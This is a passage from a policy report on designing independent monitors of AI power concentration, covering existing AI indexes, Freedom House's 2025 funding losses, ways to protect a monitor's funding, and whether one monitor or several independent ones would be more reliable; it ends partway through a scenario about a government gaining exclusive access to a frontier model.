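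The AI Index already includes one measure of concentration. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which describes the AI Index's tool for comparing countries, applies an inverted Herfindahl–Hirschman Index to the split between companies and universities in producing each country's notable AI models. If companies produced 91% of these models and universities 9%, the index before inversion would be 91² + 9² = 8,362, whether the 91% came from one company or twenty. A monitor would need to calculate the index using each company's share, which the underlying data should allow.

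*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) argued that AI indexes were often housed in organizations that had no access to government data and might not last. The point about access still holds. The AI Index has lasted so far, but HAI announced in 2025 that it would merge with another Stanford institute, and a university can reorganize or close a program.

### Epoch AI and the transparency index

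Epoch AI produces much of the original data that others repeat, including estimates of compute, and publishes its methods along with the results. This makes it the best existing source for several of a monitor's commercial indicators. The AI Index and the UN panel both use its data, so its errors can spread to both.

Like METR, Epoch AI is indirectly tied to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, whose grants it has depended on heavily. It also does paid work for AI developers, and one such project damaged its reputation. In late 2024 Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and could see most of the problems. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI admitted that it should have insisted on more openness. A monitor should refuse any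 contract that prevents it from disclosing who is paying.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, which cover the resources behind a model, the model itself and how people use it. Companies can submit information and contest their scores. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with large gaps in disclosure about training data, compute and the effects of models after release.

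The rise suggests that public scoring can lead companies to disclose more, and the fall suggests that the effect may not last. But the researchers also changed the indicators and added companies in 2025, so the averages do not show exactly how much any one company's behavior changed. A monitor that improved its questions could score the same companies on the old and new versions for a year.

The index also measures transparency rather than power, so a company that controlled the whole market could score 100 by disclosing everything. It would be more useful to a monitor as a record of what each company refuses to reveal, especially if it also covered investors' rights and access to restricted models.

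Smaller projects can begin with little money. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) describes a pilot index, built by a single researcher in Montreal, of how far people affected by AI can shape its goals, data and safeguards. The index combines public documents with outside assessments and interviews, and reports how closely different raters agree. But an index that depends on one person could easily stop when that person changes jobs.

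| Project | What it does | Money | Ties to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Compiles data from many suppliers | Philanthropy, public grants and companies | Committee members from Anthropic, Google and others |
| Epoch AI | Makes its own estimates from public evidence | Grants and paid work | Has worked for OpenAI |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Scores developers' disclosures | Mainly university research funds | Companies submit some of the evidence |

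### Pressure on universities

Tenure and academic custom protect professors who publish unwelcome results, but governments can pressure the universities that employ them. Academic freedom fell substantially in 50 countries between 2015 and 2025 and rose in nine, according to the Academic Freedom Index, which 2,357 scholars compile using V-Dem's model. Universities' freedom to govern themselves fell in 43 countries and rose in 11.

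Academic freedom has fallen unusually fast in the United States, where the AI Index and the transparency index are based. The decline began in 2020, mainly because of state governments, and sped up in 2025 when the federal government took coercive measures against universities. The decline was more gradual in Hungary, India and Turkey. The researchers who track academic freedom also found that resistance from universities, civil society and the courts can help protect it.

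These scores deserve some caution, because academics are rating their own freedom and have an interest in defending it. Some critics argue that self-governing universities suppress unpopular opinions. The researchers reply that individual scholars tend to be freer in countries where universities govern themselves, although this correlation does not prove causation. The federal measures are public record regardless, and a university that has just faced them might hesitate to host a project that reports on how the president uses AI.

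Moving the project abroad would reduce the danger but not remove it. In Universitetsläraren's *Attacks on academia reach beyond US borders*, a Swedish trade union's head of research says several projects in Sweden have had to stop, at least for now, because American funders withdrew. A government can't put pressure on an independent nonprofit by threatening its university, but the nonprofit's staff have no tenure and it may have no lawyers.

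V-Dem's structure offers a partial solution. Its principal investigators work in three countries, so no single government employs them all. But its staff and systems are mostly in Gothenburg, and the other universities could not quickly take over. A monitor could give a partner university in another country a full copy of its data and software, and the right to publish if the host could not. The partner would need to produce a trial edition every year or two, since an untested backup might fail.

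## How monitors lose their funding and how it can be protected

V-Dem's grants ran out gradually, which gave its managers some time to adjust. Freedom House, an American nonprofit that rates political freedom worldwide, lost most of its programs within a few months in 2025. The US government had frozen foreign aid in general, so the cuts did not depend on anyone in government objecting to a particular score. A monitor of AI power concentration could lose its money in a similarly broad cut, or because a funder disliked its findings.

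### Freedom House and the aid freeze

Freedom House has published its best-known report, *Freedom in the World*, since 1973. It also helps activists and political prisoners abroad, mostly with federal grants. According to Freedom House's *Financial Statements* (2026), those grants provided $80.0 million of its $90.0 million revenue in the year to June 2024. They still provided $64.1 million of $69.3 million in the following financial year, which was more than half over when the freeze began.

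President Trump ordered the freeze on January 20, 2025. Freedom House says that it led to the end of more than 80% of the organization's programs and activities, and to large layoffs. The effect on its publications varied:

| Publication | Subject | Funding | Effect of the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freedom in the World* | Political rights and civil liberties | Private | Many country reports shortened in the 2025 edition |
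| *Freedom on the Net* | Internet freedom in 72 countries | State Department paid half | Lost the grant in March 2025; continued with other money |
| *Nations in Transit* | Democracy in formerly communist countries | Lost all of it | Production stopped |
| China Dissent Monitor | Protests in China | Mainly US government | Offline for several months; donors paid to restart it in June 2025 |

*Freedom in the World* lost staff and funding even though no government money paid for it. Freedom House laid off some of the report's staff, who also worked on projects that had lost their grants, and moved general funds away from the report to cover other costs. In the year to June 2025, international programs covered about $11.6 million of the organization's shared costs, such as administration and rent, while research and publications covered about $0.5 million. When most of the international programs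 ended, Freedom House lost much of the money that had paid for these shared costs.

Research and publications cost Freedom House $4.0 million that year, less than 6% of its spending. Its $4.9 million in reserves without donor restrictions could have paid for its research for more than a year, but for the whole organization for less than four weeks. A separate research body with the same reserves might have kept publishing in full while it looked for new donors, though it would also have had to pay for its own offices and accountants.

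The damage to *Freedom on the Net* took longer to appear. Before the cuts, more than 95 outside researchers contributed, according to Freedom House's *Acknowledgements and Sources*. *Freedom on the Net 2025 Acknowledgements* (Freedom House 2025) names about 20 outside experts and groups, and mentions anonymous experts from four countries. The next edition covered 38 countries, down from 72. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson 2026) reports that internet freedom declined globally for the 16th year in a row, with 16 of the 38 countries getting worse and eight improving. Freedom House chose the 38 to cover a range of regions and types of government, so the overall finding may well be right, but readers no longer learn what happened in the other 34 countries.

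By late 2026 Freedom House had recovered some of its output. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) covers 195 countries and 13 territories. In November it launched a quarterly tracker of American democracy with the Charles F. Kettering Foundation (Freedom House, *Expanding and Defending Freedom Around the World*). The foundation had already promised *Freedom in the World* $500,000 over two years (Freedom House, *Charles F. Kettering Foundation Pledges Multiyear Support for Freedom in the World*, 2025). The gift is useful, but at $250,000 a year it would cover only about 6% of the cost of research and publications.

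Private donors did not immediately replace Freedom House's lost grants. Gifts from companies, foundations and individuals fell from $8.8 million to $4.1 million in the year to June 2025. Freedom House counts an unconditional multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it, so the fall may exaggerate the drop in support. It is now trying to raise $85 million over five years.

### Damage beyond Freedom House

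The National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a nonprofit that makes grants to democratic groups abroad, shows how vulnerable an organization with one funder can be, although it is not a monitor. Despite its name, it has almost no endowment. NED's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2026) puts its revenue at $298 million in the year to September 2025, of which $296 million came from the US government. NED's net assets of $6.9 million would have covered about eight days of spending.

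In February 2025 the National Endowment for Democracy (NED) said it could not reach its accounts at the Treasury, Texas Public Radio (2025) reported. NED went to court and secured its funding for the year, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025). The administration then proposed to end its funding altogether. Congress refused in February 2026 and kept the funding at the previous year's level, according to Foreign Policy for America's *Democracy and Human Rights*. But NED had to cut its workforce by 35%, according to its own *NED’s Sharpened Execution*. A monitor may not get its experienced staff back when a court or legislature restores its budget.

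*When Aid Fades* also shows how many other groups depended on US funding. It combines two surveys from spring 2025, covering 276 organizations that work on democracy, human rights, governance and peacebuilding. Nearly half received at least 50% of their budgets from the US. The US government ended almost 70% of its awards in these fields, worth more than $14 billion. The organizations were not a random sample, and those that had lost money had more reason to answer.

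Many of these groups provide services or campaign for change, so their losses are only partly relevant to a monitor. But international monitors often rely on local journalists and researchers for evidence. Newswav's *US foreign aid cuts harm human rights globally* quotes a Human Rights Watch official who says the cuts have made abuses harder to document. A monitor with a secure budget could still lose the people who tell it how a ministry is using AI.

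Internet-freedom grants are less relevant because most of them pay for technology, such as tools for getting around censorship. *US funding for global internet freedom 'effectively gutted'* (Down, 2026) reports that the funding cuts threaten technologies that helped Iranian protesters coordinate. These grants still bear on monitoring because the State Department bureau that financed such tools had also paid for half of *Freedom on the Net*. According to Foreign Policy for America, the department eliminated every post in the bureau's global programs office in 2025, when the office was managing 391 grants.

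The department still does some monitoring of its own through its annual human rights reports. But Foreign Policy for America, an advocacy group, says that the 2025 reports dropped or narrowed sections on free expression and peaceful assembly, and left out some abuses by governments friendly to President Trump. Protecting a monitor's budget is therefore of little use if its funder can change what it reports on.

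In January 2026 the US administration decided to leave 66 international bodies, calling them wasteful or contrary to American interests. Most deal with subjects such as climate, trade and development. The withdrawals most relevant here are from International IDEA, the Venice Commission and the United Nations University, whose staff help draft the UN AI panel's reports. The president also withdrew the United States from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that cooperate on internet freedom. Losing one member does not close such a body, and International IDEA still published its critical findings about the United States eight months after the announcement.

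### The administration's reasons

The government justified its order freezing aid by arguing that much of the foreign aid system did not serve American interests and even worked against American values. An elected government is entitled to change what it pays for. Freedom House replies that its programs strengthened American security and that the country's adversaries cheered when the programs closed. Even someone who accepts the government's reasons could object to how abruptly it acted, since Congress had already approved the money and people at risk were partway through getting help.

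The White House budget office made more specific complaints about NED, which National Endowment for Democracy's *Fact-Sheet* disputes:

| Complaint | NED's reply |
|---|---|
| It hid details of its grants | It obeyed disclosure law, paused its public list to protect grantees, and published a new one in April 2025 |
| It funded a Ukrainian group that exposed US journalists' personal details and attacked the president's allies | The group appears to be a private firm, Molfar, which it never funded |
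| It funded a foundation that blacklisted conservative American media | It funded only a British affiliate's work on foreign media, and ended the relationship when it learned of the work on American media |

In its last reply, NED partly concedes the point, because it funded an organization involved in rating American media, though it says none of its money went to that work. Critics of a monitor could similarly use one controversial partner to attack its whole budget. Publishing the terms of every partnership before anyone asks would help.

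### Did American money influence Freedom House's scores?

Critics have long accused Freedom House of favoring American allies. In a 2016 article, the political scientist Nils Steiner tested whether it rated countries with close ties to the United States more generously than other measures of democracy did. He found strong evidence of bias for the years before 1988, but the results for later years were less clear.

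This suggests that Freedom House's ratings were biased during the Cold War, but it does not show that federal money caused the bias. One political scientist, Raymond Gastil, produced most of the early ratings, and a larger team took over at about the time the evidence of bias weakened. Freedom House's programs abroad, which brought in most of its federal money, expanded from 1997, after the Cold War. Shared political views or one person's judgment may explain the early scores better than funding. The other measures could also have been biased.

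More recently, Freedom House has still criticized its main funder, the US government. It lowered the US score from 93 out of 100 in 2005 to 84 in 2024, before the funding cuts, and to 81 in 2025. But a low score for the United States is weak evidence about how Freedom House treats American allies.

A monitor could run a test like Steiner's on its own ratings every year. Suppose it rated companies linked to its donors 6 points higher than outside evaluators did, and all other companies 1 point higher. The 5-point difference would be a good reason to have someone else check the scores, though it would not prove that donors had influenced them.

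### Many funders

A monitor with five equal funders keeps 80% of its budget if one leaves, whereas *Freedom on the Net* lost half. Capping each funder at 20% would be sensible, but funders often leave at the same time. In 2025, both the United States and European governments were reducing their aid. *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support* (Youngs and Carothers, 2026) found that other established donor governments had kept many of their commitments but had not substantially expanded their support to make up for American cuts.

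A long list of donors can also hide a shared source of money. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2023* (2023) lists the National Endowment for Democracy (NED) alongside private donors, although almost all of NED's money comes from the US government. Under a 20% cap, a monitor should count such a gift as government money. Otherwise one budget decision could cut off several of the monitor's funders at once (a common-cause failure).

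Youngs and Carothers propose a pooled global fund for democratic reformers, managed by people from different regions. A similar fund for monitors would make it harder for a donor to punish a monitor for a particular finding, because the fund's managers would choose the grants. But a monitor that got all its money from the pool would again have only one funder, and donors could still stop contributing to it.

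### Endowments

An endowment is a stock of investments whose returns pay for an organization's work. The amount needed is the yearly budget divided by the share of the endowment spent each year. V-Dem's reduced budget of SEK 15 million, at a 4% draw, would require

SEK 15 million ÷ 0.04 = SEK 375 million

or about $37.5 million. The answer depends heavily on the draw:

| Yearly budget | Endowment at 3% | At 4% | At 5% |
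|---|---|---|---|
| SEK 15 million | SEK 500 million | SEK 375 million | SEK 300 million |
| SEK 25 million (V-Dem's 2024 budget) | SEK 833 million | SEK 625 million | SEK 500 million |

A 4% draw keeps its value forever only if the investments earn at least 4% a year after fees and inflation. If markets fell by 30%, the SEK 375 million endowment would shrink to SEK 262.5 million and the draw would drop to SEK 10.5 million. The monitor could limit the drop by drawing 4% of the endowment's average value over three years. If the endowment had stood at SEK 375 million in each of the two years before the crash, the draw would be SEK 13.5 million.

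Few donors give on this scale. Freedom House's *Investing in Freedom's Future* (2026) lists eight priorities for the $85 million, including an endowment for *Freedom in the World*, a reserve fund, a headquarters and help for activists. Even if Freedom House put the whole sum into an endowment, a 4% draw would produce $3.4 million a year, less than its research and publications cost in 2025. *Freedom in the World* alone would presumably need less.

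There is also a good argument for spending the money sooner. SEK 375 million would pay for 25 years of V-Dem's work at its 2025 budget, even without investment returns. A donor who expects AI to change the distribution of power within ten years might prefer a larger monitor now to a smaller permanent one.

Governments can also weaken an endowment. In 2025 Congress raised the top tax rate on the investment income of rich private universities from 1.4% to 8%. A government could freeze a monitor's assets or challenge its tax exemption, so keeping some of the money in another country would be safer. The investments can also create a conflict of interest, because an ordinary global stock fund holds Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. The monitor would gain when those companies' share prices rose, unless it excluded them and accepted a less diversified fund.

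Secure funding also protects a monitor that does bad work, because no funder could threaten to withdraw if the staff became careless or partisan. Regular outside evaluations, like those the OECD recommends for fiscal councils, would partly make up for this.

### Levies on industry

A government can require an industry to pay for a monitor. The United States did this for its accounting standards after the energy company Enron collapsed. Until then, the Financial Accounting Standards Board had relied partly on voluntary contributions from the companies and accountants who used its rules. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 replaced those contributions with a compulsory fee. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and sets auditing standards, and funded it through a similar fee.

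Each year regulators set the total fee and divide most of it among listed companies by market value. A company that dislikes a rule cannot withhold its share, because auditors generally may not approve its accounts while its fee is overdue.

An AI levy could be based on compute instead of market value. Suppose a monitor cost $10 million a year and charged the five developers in Epoch AI's table of users in proportion to the computing power they were using in December 2025. OpenAI, with 1.74 million of the 6.13 million units, would pay about $2.8 million, and SpaceXAI about $1.0 million. The companies could easily afford these amounts, though they might dispute the compute estimates. The total should stay fixed as compute grows, so that the monitor has no financial interest in the industry's expansion.

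A levy makes it much harder for companies to cut off a monitor's funding, but the government can still do so. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the audit board's budget every year. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on the commission's power to remove board members. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the commission, though the Senate's rules kept that provision out of the final budget law. A levy would therefore suit a monitor of companies better than one that had to criticize the government collecting the money. A legislature could help by setting the levy for several years at a time.

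### Multi-year core grants

Core funding pays for an organization as a whole, while project funding pays for one product or study. *When Aid Fades* urges donors to give more flexible core support. Such support might have let Freedom House keep the staff who split their time between *Freedom in the World* and projects that lost their grants. It would also make a monitor less likely to choose its subjects based on what funders would pay for.

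A multi-year grant protects a monitor only to the extent that the funder is obliged to pay it. The State Department terminated a multi-year grant for *Freedom on the Net* on March 4, 2025. In September 2025, NED had not yet earned about $300 million of its federal grants, roughly a year's spending, and was entitled to the money only if it met the grants' conditions. A monitor would be safer if funders paid in advance, or into an account run by a neutral trustee, and could take money back only for fraud or a failure to do the work.

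Even a funder that honors its grant agreement can decline to renew, which gives the monitor a reason to soften its reports in a grant's last year. The monitor could take equal three-year grants from three funders, ending in different years, so that ordinary nonrenewal would cost it at most a third of its budget in any one year. Each funder could also decide on renewal a year early, before seeing the monitor's last report under the grant.

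### Firewalls

Freedom House has what is called an editorial firewall, since it says that donors have no influence over its findings. The 2025 freeze showed that it had no financial firewall between *Freedom in the World* and the rest of the organization. A monitor within a larger host would need its own bank account, reserves and key staff, and a written rule against using its money to rescue other projects. In a crisis, a host might reasonably use money from most of its projects, but if it wants to be free to use up the monitor's budget too, it should not promise an unbroken record.

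Freedom House separates some of its money by subject. It said in 2025 that private American donations paid for all of the US research in *Freedom on the Net*, so the Dutch government, another donor, did not pay for criticism of the United States. A monitor could likewise refuse to use a donor's money for any assessment of that donor. The separation would be incomplete, because a gift for one subject frees up money for others.

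Neither kind of firewall can stop staff from guessing what a large donor would like. Publishing the grant contracts would at least let readers check whether a donor could comment on drafts, choose subjects or end the grant early.

### Money from people who may be watched

An AI monitor may find it easiest to raise money from technology companies and people who have become rich from AI. Some already support similar work. Google helped pay for *Freedom on the Net* in 2025, and Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025 Acknowledgements* (2025) lists both Google and Meta. METR and Epoch AI have indirect ties to Anthropic investors through Coefficient Giving, and one of the UN panel's donors is a fund built on technology wealth.

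A monitor has to disclose such gifts accurately, but Freedom House's acknowledgements for *Freedom in the World* 2026 are inconsistent. The booklet credits the Kettering Foundation but not Google or Meta, while the web page, *Freedom in the World 2026 Acknowledgements* (2026), credits Google and Meta but not Kettering. The web list matches the one for the 2025 edition, so Freedom House may have failed to update it. Readers still cannot be sure whether two leading AI developers paid for the latest report.

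The cleanest policy for a monitor of AI power would be to refuse all money from anyone with a financial stake in AI companies. One objection is that this could leave it with no money, or make it more dependent on governments, which it would also have to watch. Many philanthropists also own shares in AI companies through ordinary investment funds, so a complete ban would exclude almost everyone with enough money to help.

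As a workable compromise, the monitor could refuse gifts from AI developers and their executives, and accept money from other donors with large AI investments only under strict conditions. The donor would have to give cash instead of shares, pay the full amount at the start, stay under the 20% cap and have no say in appointments. These conditions would prevent a donor from withdrawing the money after a critical report. The monitor might still hope for a second gift, so it could also agree not to accept one from the same donor for five years.

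### Preparing for a cut

Since every protection can fail, a monitor should decide in advance what it would cut first. It could choose a small set of indicators, companies and countries to measure every year, even if its funding fell, and treat the rest as optional. If *Freedom on the Net* had always reported a separate average for the same 38 countries, readers could have followed that average through the cuts.

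The monitor should also keep enough money in reserve to publish one more edition and put its data and methods in order. With an annual budget of SEK 15 million, a six-month reserve would be SEK 7.5 million, which is far easier to raise than an endowment.

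## One authoritative monitor or several independent ones

Any single host for a monitor of AI power concentration would have a weak point. For example, a government could dismiss the monitor's head, a company could end its access, or a donor could stop funding it. Several monitors in different places would be harder to silence all at once, but each would have less money, and they might contradict one another. The protection from extra monitors depends mainly on whether one event could disable them all.

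### The case for one monitor

A single recognized finding is easy to cite, and a company that dislikes it can't point to a friendlier one.

One monitor can also do more research with the same money. Suppose funders have $9 million a year, and each monitor needs $2 million for lawyers, secure computers and administration. One monitor would have $7 million left for research. Three would have $1 million each, or $3 million in total, and might spend some of that duplicating each other's work. People who understand both chip supply and military procurement are also scarce.

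A single monitor would have more bargaining power when asking companies for data. If there were several, a company could cooperate with whichever asked the easiest questions, whereas refusing the only recognized monitor would look like refusing scrutiny. Companies could also fairly object to giving trade secrets to three organizations instead of one, because each extra copy could leak.

A single monitor would also make it clear who was responsible. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* recounts a dispute from the early 1940s in which the political scientist Herman Finer argued that democratic government depends on clear lines of command and control. If a single monitor missed a seizure of power, legislators would know to question the head of that monitor.

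Many scholars regard duplication in government simply as waste. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), reports that the US government had 82 programs to improve teacher quality and 80 to promote economic development. Doran argues that such overlap arises mostly by accident, as congressional committees protect their own jurisdiction. AI monitors could multiply in the same way if each ministry set up its own, and they would all answer to one government.

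### Why duplication can make institutions more reliable

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic defense of duplication in a 1969 article, "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". He begins with an emergency landing he lived through as a passenger. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, but the pilot compensated with other parts of the aircraft. Landau argued that government agencies need similar spare capacity, and that reformers who tried to remove all overlap were making government less reliable.

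John von Neumann developed the mathematics of redundancy while trying to build dependable computers from unreliable vacuum tubes. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that he fed the same data into several identical machines and accepted the majority's answer, so the whole system could be more reliable than any of its parts. Landau, quoted at length in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), applied the idea to public agencies, arguing that each added backup raises costs by the same amount but cuts the chance of total failure by a constant factor.

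Landau also valued duplication as a way to find mistakes. *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a post on the American defense procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes his warning that an organization with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. The post gives rocket launches as an example. The Defense Department was paying over $400 million per launch on average, and it became clear that a launch could cost under $100 million only when SpaceX built a competing rocket. Economists exposed Argentina's false inflation figures in a similar way, by collecting prices themselves.

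Vincent and Elinor Ostrom developed a related idea, polycentric governance, in which many centers of decision have overlapping responsibilities and no single authority controls the rest. In *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom imagines a coast where any change to the fishing rules has a 1-in-10 chance of failing. Under one authority, a failed change harms the whole coast. With three independent authorities, each still fails one time in ten, but all three fail together only one time in 1,000. (Ostrom gives this as 1 in 100, which is the figure for two authorities.)

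Real fisheries offer some support. In Maine, groups of lobster fishers known as harbor gangs control who may fish in each territory, while the state protects breeding lobsters. When many local groups were failing to enforce the rules in the late 1920s, the state stepped in, and stocks had recovered by the late 1930s. *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (McGinnis, 2016) cites studies of American cities in which people living under more polycentric systems felt safer and were happier with their police. This is only indirect evidence for AI monitors, because few people can see how a government uses AI in the way that residents can see how their local police behave.

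All these arguments depend on the separate bodies being independent in practice. Elinor Ostrom's *Prize Lecture* (2009) describes polycentric systems as having centers that are "formally independent of each other", and adds that whether they function independently is an empirical question.

### How a shared cause defeats the arithmetic

Suppose each of three monitors has a 20% chance of being silenced within a decade. If the three risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is

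0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Now suppose that half of each monitor's risk comes from one event that would close all three, such as a budget decision by a government that funds them all. The event has a 10% chance of happening within the decade. For each monitor's total risk to stay at 20%, its separate risk must be about 11.1%, because 1 − (0.9 × 0.889) = 0.2. The chance of losing all three is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 10.1%

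The possibility of this common-cause failure makes total silence almost 13 times as likely. Adding more monitors barely helps:

| Number of monitors | Chance of losing all: no shared risk | 2% shared risk | 10% shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

Separate funders, countries and data sources matter more than the number of monitors, because they reduce the risk that all the monitors fail together. Two monitors with a 2% risk of failing together are safer than five with a 10% risk. A single monitor that used the pooled money to halve its own risk of failure would do as well as three monitors with a 10% risk of failing together.

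These percentages are invented, but aircraft show how large the effect can be. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *Common Cause Failures* (2008) examines an airliner with three electrical power channels, each of which failed about once in 1,000 flights. If the failures had been independent, the plane would have lost all three channels about once in a billion flights. In service, all three failed together several hundred times more often than that.

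The same course notes describe a crew that switched off every generator on a plane because of an alarming reading, when the generators were fine and the one meter they shared was faulty. AI monitors could have a similar problem. If Epoch AI made a mistake, for example, readers might think the AI Index and the UN panel had confirmed it, when both had only reused Epoch's data. Monitors can also share funders and bosses. The US president, for instance, can dismiss the leaders of several agencies.

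Engineers try to reduce shared failures by giving backup systems different designs. Downer reports that this helps, but less than full independence would, partly because engineers with similar training tend to make similar choices. Backup systems can also use different inputs, as when Navy navigators compare a satellite position with bearings from landmarks. One AI monitor could estimate compute from chip sales, another from data centers' electricity use, and a third from surveys of cloud customers. A misleading sales figure would then affect only one of them, though a broad secrecy law could still deprive all three of data.

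### Temperature records and credit ratings

Several groups independently calculate the world's average temperature. They include NASA, the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, Britain's Met Office working with the University of East Anglia, and the nonprofit Berkeley Earth. Each has its own way of filling gaps in the data and correcting for changes in equipment.

This proved useful after 2009, when hackers released emails from the University of East Anglia and critics accused its climate scientists of manipulating data. The physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the existing records, led a new analysis at Berkeley Earth. Some of the money came from a foundation of Charles Koch, whose company had large oil interests. Muller's team found almost the same warming as the other groups. The result was persuasive because neither the team nor its funders had an obvious reason to want it.

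The temperature records are not fully independent because they share many weather stations and ship measurements. In November 2008, NASA published an October figure that was too high because a NOAA data file repeated September's readings for many stations, mostly in Russia. Outsiders noticed within days because the data were public.

The records also differ slightly. In six of them, 2024 was between about 1.46°C and 1.62°C warmer than the late 19th century, and it was the hottest year on record in all six. The World Meteorological Organization combined them into one headline figure for the public, 1.55°C, and each group kept its own figure.

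There were also several credit rating agencies, but that did not protect investors. Before 2008, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch gave their highest rating to huge numbers of securities backed by risky American mortgages. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings, so each agency risked losing business to a more generous competitor.

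The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, which was another common-cause error. A pool of mortgages looks safe if borrowers default independently, but much riskier if one slump could hit them all. The agencies replied that hardly anyone had foreseen the crash. That is largely true, but three raters that miss the same risk are not much better than one.

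More competition may even have made credit ratings worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's became more generous and less accurate at predicting defaults as Fitch gained market share. Private AI evaluators could face similar pressure, because a developer that chooses its own evaluators can choose lenient ones. Developers should therefore have no say in which monitor examines them.

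### What several monitors cost

Several monitors will sometimes disagree, and someone has to decide what counts as a warning. Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) extends Landau's theory to cover two kinds of error, which for a monitor would be missed abuses and false alarms. Suppose each of three monitors independently misses 30% of real abuses and raises a false alarm in 5% of innocent cases:

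| Who must raise the alarm | Real abuses missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor working alone | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 65.7% | 0.01% |

No single rule is best for avoiding both missed cases and false accusations, so the monitors could start a joint investigation whenever one of them raised an alarm, but endorse an accusation only when two had reached it from different evidence.

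Companies and governments will also cite whichever monitor's findings favor them most, and may set up friendly monitors, as governments do with "zombie" election observers. Selective citation can mislead people even when every monitor is honest. Suppose a company controls 40% of a market, and unbiased monitors estimate its share with a typical error of 5 percentage points. The lowest estimate will average about 36% with three monitors and about 32% with ten. Publishing every estimate next to the median would make selective citation easier to spot.

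Shared responsibility can make people careless. Downer summarizes the political scientist Scott Sagan's warning about "social shirking", in which each person assumes that someone else will do the job. If one careful monitor missed 10% of abuses and three careless ones each missed half, the three would together miss 12.5%, even if their mistakes were independent. Ting (2003) points out in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* that earlier theories overlooked such problems because they took agencies' behavior as given.

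Sagan also warned that people take more risks when they believe they have a backup. NASA knew the space shuttle's O-ring seals were a problem but trusted them because each had a second seal behind it. A legislature might similarly neglect its own oversight because several monitors already exist. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three arguments against redundancy, including the one about shared failures.

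The public may not know whom to blame, either. McGinnis makes this point about polycentric government in general, where people can struggle to tell which official is responsible for a bad result. Monitors could reduce the problem by choosing one monitor to lead on each subject and another to check its work.

One monitor's failure can also harm the rest. Downer gives the example of a plane that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. The plane would be lost on about 2.8% of flights with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines cause more losses through explosions than they prevent through total power failure. Similarly, if one monitor leaked trade secrets, companies might stop cooperating with all of them, so a few careful monitors would be safer than a network that anyone could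 join.

### A network with a small secretariat

An intermediate design would keep three to five monitors separate but have a small secretariat maintain common definitions, set a publication calendar and present the monitors' findings side by side. Maine's lobster fishery developed something similar. After the state created local zones with elected councils, the councils almost immediately formed an informal "council of councils" to handle wider problems.

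The secretariat should not edit members' reports, choose their leaders or hold their money. Downer explains that the equipment that manages backup systems is often itself a single point of failure, because giving it a backup would require more equipment to manage that backup. If the secretariat closed, the members should be able to publish the next edition without it.

Shared definitions make findings comparable, but they can also spread a mistake. If the agreed definition of control left out cloud contracts, every member would miss companies that gained power through them. Each member should therefore also publish at least one measure of its own design.

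Members in different countries could protect past work by keeping copies of one another's public data, software and reports, with the right to publish them. If they exchanged data before calculating scores, they could also spot late changes like those that raised China's rank in the World Bank's Doing Business report. Contracts or secrecy laws may forbid copying confidential evidence, but where the law allowed, a member could at least share a list of the documents it held.

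The members should also agree on who would take over each indicator if the member responsible for it closed. The agreement could take effect when a member missed two scheduled reports, lost half its funding or had its director dismissed without a stated reason. In May 2025 NOAA stopped updating its database of weather disasters that cost at least $1 billion. The nonprofit Climate Central hired the scientist who had run the database and relaunched it that October. An agreed successor that already had the data could probably have relaunched it sooner.

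A successor would need money as well as data. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates note that when one power channel fails, the others carry more load and become more likely to fail. A closing member's reserves could go to its successor if donors had agreed beforehand. The member and its successor should also have different main funders, since the 2025 aid cuts hit many organizations at once.

### If a government gained exclusive access to a frontier model

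Suppose a government secretly orders a leading developer to withdraw its strongest model from all other customers, citing the danger of cyberattacks. Only the government's own agencies may now use it. The network has three members: a nonprofit in that country, a university group abroad and a team of technical evaluators in a third country. It could respond as follows:

1. **Notice the change.** Foreign customers tell the university group that they have lost access. The evaluators can no longer run their monthly tests, and the nonprofit finds a large new contract in public budget records.
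2. **Apply a definition agreed in advance.** The network might define exclusive access as more than 30 days in which one government can use a frontier model and no independent body can. The secretariat asks the government and the developer who may use the model, under what law, for which tasks, until when and who reviews its use. It publishes the questions and any answers.
3. **Investigate separately.** The nonprofit studies the contract, the evaluators estimate how far the model is ahead of the best public one, and the university group examines whether courts and legislators can review its use. They exchange conclusions only once these are final.
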